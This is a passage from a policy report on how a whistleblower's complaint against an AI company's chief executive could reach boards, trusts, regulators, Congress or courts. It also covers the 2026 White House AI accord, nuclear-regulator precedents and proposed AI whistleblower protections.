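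If Anthropic's directors proved a complaint like the engineer's and did nothing, the trustees could replace a majority of them with people willing to act. The founders could not outvote the trustees on those seats, but they might be able to weaken the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an original design in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survives the share sale, the founders would presumably need other shareholders to join them.

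The trustees also have to learn of the complaint, but the briefings Anthropic promises them need not mention it. The directors should therefore agree now to send the trustees the findings of any inquiry into a senior leader.

Family ties further complicate a complaint about the chief executive. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from needing a fully independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. She also chairs the board. The audit committee is a better place to send such a complaint, since Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all its members are independent. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, could chair any board discussion of the complaint.

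OpenAI has no controlling founder. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. This arrangement was part of the company's 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose if OpenAI met certain conditions.

Sam Altman cannot outvote directors who want to dismiss him. The danger at OpenAI is that the board could act but won't. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, though not the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, also sit on the company's board, so they would be reviewing their own inaction. They also choose their own successors. If they ignored a proven complaint, an attorney general could investigate whether they had breached their duties to the charity and ask a court to intervene. This remedy is slow, but it doesn't depend on any vote that OpenAI's leaders control.

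### Taking the complaint to an outside overseer

An engineer who expects the board to do nothing can go to an outside overseer, a body beyond the company's control that can receive a complaint or compel answers.

| Overseer | Who can use it | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Anyone, though SB 53 protects only covered employees | Demand records, sue AI developers, supervise charities | Needs a court to impose penalties |
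| SEC | Anyone, including anonymously | Compel documents and testimony, seek fines and bans on running public companies | Covers only securities law |
| EU AI Office | Mainly people who work for or with a model developer | Demand information, test models, fine companies | Covers only the AI Act |
| Congress | Anyone | Hold public hearings, issue subpoenas through its committees | Cannot punish or dismiss an executive |
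| Delaware courts | Shareholders of Delaware companies | Order companies to hand over records, hold directors and officers liable | Shareholders need some evidence before they start |

The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. The power to demand records matters more. If the company in the failed-test case had published the false result, state investigators could ask for the test records and the messages about them.

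The SEC comes closest to being able to remove a founder. If a chief executive has deceived investors, the agency can ask a court to ban them from serving as an officer or director of a public company, however many shares they own. In 2018 it sued Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, but he remained chief executive. In larger cases, the SEC also pays successful tipsters 10% to 30% of the money it collects.

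The EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reasons for a fine include giving the office misleading information, so the engineer would have a strong case if the company had sent it the false result. The company would pay the fine, not the chief executive.

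Congress can question anyone, but it has a harder time getting answers. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about its fired safety researchers were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own. According to Constantin, they complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, on August 31, had left out employees' warnings about poor monitoring. Their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, including the committees that can compel answers. Hearings can also bring out facts that a board has not published.

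In Delaware, a shareholder usually begins by demanding company records. The shareholder needs a proper purpose and, if that purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, some credible evidence of it. Since the state changed its law in 2025, shareholders have mostly received formal documents such as minutes and board presentations, not emails. In the failed-test case, they would probably get the slide that reported a pass but not the message that contradicted it.

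A shareholder can then sue the directors for failing to oversee the company. These claims are hard to win, because the shareholder must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignored a warning. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors cannot later claim they never received a warning if the audit committee was sent a written complaint, so the engineer's letter could put pressure on a reluctant board even if the engineer never sued anyone. Since 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery has recognized that officers have a duty of oversight too.

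SpaceX's shareholders have fewer options because it is a Texas company. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) describes a 2025 Texas law that narrows shareholders' rights to inspect records and lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of stock. SpaceX also bans shareholder class actions. Its bylaws send disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear them, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Arbitration is normally private, so it would be less likely to produce the kind of public testimony that revealed the complaint against Altman.

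Delaware courts don't always restrain a founder either. A judge there found that Musk had controlled the process Tesla's board used to set his 2018 pay, and canceled the award. In December 2025 the state's Supreme Court restored it and gave the shareholder who sued one dollar in damages, according to The National Law Review.

### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly left AI companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

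Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The team and the outside reviewer are both to report to an independent committee of the board. This reporting line is sensible because the team can take a failed test to the directors without first persuading the chief executive.

But the accord does not cover accusations against executives. The auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They might discover that the filter made the second test run meaningless, but their task does not include determining whether the chief executive knew this when addressing the board. The published commitments also include no channel for employees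 to accuse a leader.

The commitments also do not specify who chooses the auditor, who can dismiss it, or whether it may publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A chief executive could therefore hire a friendly firm and still comply, as long as the firm eventually reported to the committee.

On December 3 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It would be better for the committees to meet first, so that the directors could choose the auditor and settle its terms before it started work.

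*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that a company under a voluntary regime can share what it wants and hide the rest. It points out that OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after signing the accord. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI disputes the researchers' account, but the argument holds either way because the accord gives outsiders no right to find out who is correct.

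### How the nuclear regulator handles accusations against managers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to keep complaints from going back to the people they accuse. Workers at nuclear plants can take safety allegations to the commission. Because it cannot investigate all of them itself, it often asks the plant's owner to look into an allegation and report back. Under its Management Directive 8.8, however, it does not do this if the allegation is against the company's management or the people who would normally handle it. It also keeps the case if asking the company could expose the worker or compromise an investigation.

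The commission's own inspectors then examine the allegation, or its Office of Investigations takes over if someone may have broken the rules deliberately. The commission can punish individuals as well as companies, and can ban a person from licensed nuclear work.

A regulator can also order outside supervision. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut complained of retaliation for raising safety concerns, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to hire an independent third party, approved by the commission, to oversee how the company handled such concerns. Millstone's reactors were shut down at the time and needed the commission's permission to restart, so the owner had a strong reason to cooperate.

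An AI regulator would struggle to copy that leverage without a similar power to stop a company from operating, but it could much more easily copy the rule against sending complaints back to the accused. The California Attorney General's office could adopt that rule for its whistleblower hotline, so that nobody forwards a complaint about a chief executive to that person's general counsel for comment. The SEC and the EU AI Office could publicly promise to do the same, which might persuade a frightened employee to call.

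### Proposals for AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

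The letter asked companies to stop enforcing such promises against people who raise concerns about risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. It also asked them to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after those channels failed.

That anonymous process would suit the failed-test case well, because the engineer could write to all three recipients at once and a founder could not suppress the complaint by replacing the directors. But the letter called for voluntary commitments about risk, and did not specify who would investigate an executive or what would happen if the complaint proved true.

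The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and her co-authors consider this much broader than SB 53's catastrophic-risk standard. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

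The bill has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate voted in July against opening debate on the defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

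Even if it passed, the act would protect the engineer without requiring anyone to investigate the chief executive. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and her co-authors write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A lawsuit might settle such a dispute years later, but an independent inquiry could have looked at the evidence before the dismissal.

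A standing independent investigator could examine complaints when the board cannot or will not act. Companies would agree in advance to let it copy records and interview staff whenever a credible complaint named a senior leader. They would pay into a common fund, as in the Gujarat audits, so that no single company could withhold the money. The investigator would report first to the independent directors. If they did not act within, say, 60 days, it would send the findings to the relevant regulator and publish a summary.

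Such a body could investigate and publish even if a founder had replaced the whole board, but removing the founder would still require a regulator or a court. The body's access would have to be guaranteed by law or by a contract that the company could not cancel during an inquiry, because a founder under investigation would have good reason to cut it off.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, could provide part of this. It would create an under secretary of commerce to license independent organizations that assess AI companies' practices and their responses to risks. The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The assessors would examine only companies, but lawmakers could add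 the task of investigating accusations against individuals.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the administration might create an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. The watchdog would reportedly vet AI models. But FINRA can also ban individuals from the brokerage business, and an AI watchdog with that power could remove a founder even when the board could not.

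### Trade secrets, politics and expertise

AI companies have good reason to worry about outsiders copying their files, but an investigator can usually settle a complaint about an executive without taking away training methods or model weights. An expert who has to repeat a test can do it on the company's own computers. Nuclear inspectors already work with information that could help a saboteur, under strict rules on who may see it.

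Political pressure is a more serious problem. A government that can block a company's products or approve its exports can reward friendly executives and punish critics. The President lobbied Nvidia's directors on Huang's behalf during their own inquiry. Opposition politicians have motives too. After the November elections, Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for their subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even an innocent chief executive could reasonably fear an investigator who answered to either side.

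Fixed terms and limits on party membership would help but would not be enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has both, and President Trump still dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. A private investigator with a common fund would be harder for a president to control but easier for the companies to control. The investigator's board should therefore include people chosen by neither the companies nor the government, such as retired judges appointed by a court. A duty to publish a summary of every case, including those that cleared the executive, would make it harder for anyone to hide an inconvenient result.

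Expertise is scarce because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, or hope to. An investigator could hire former employees, but would have to keep them away from cases about their old bosses and bar them for a few years from returning to the company. It would need few of them, because only technical questions, such as whether the second run in the failed-test case counted, require a specialist.
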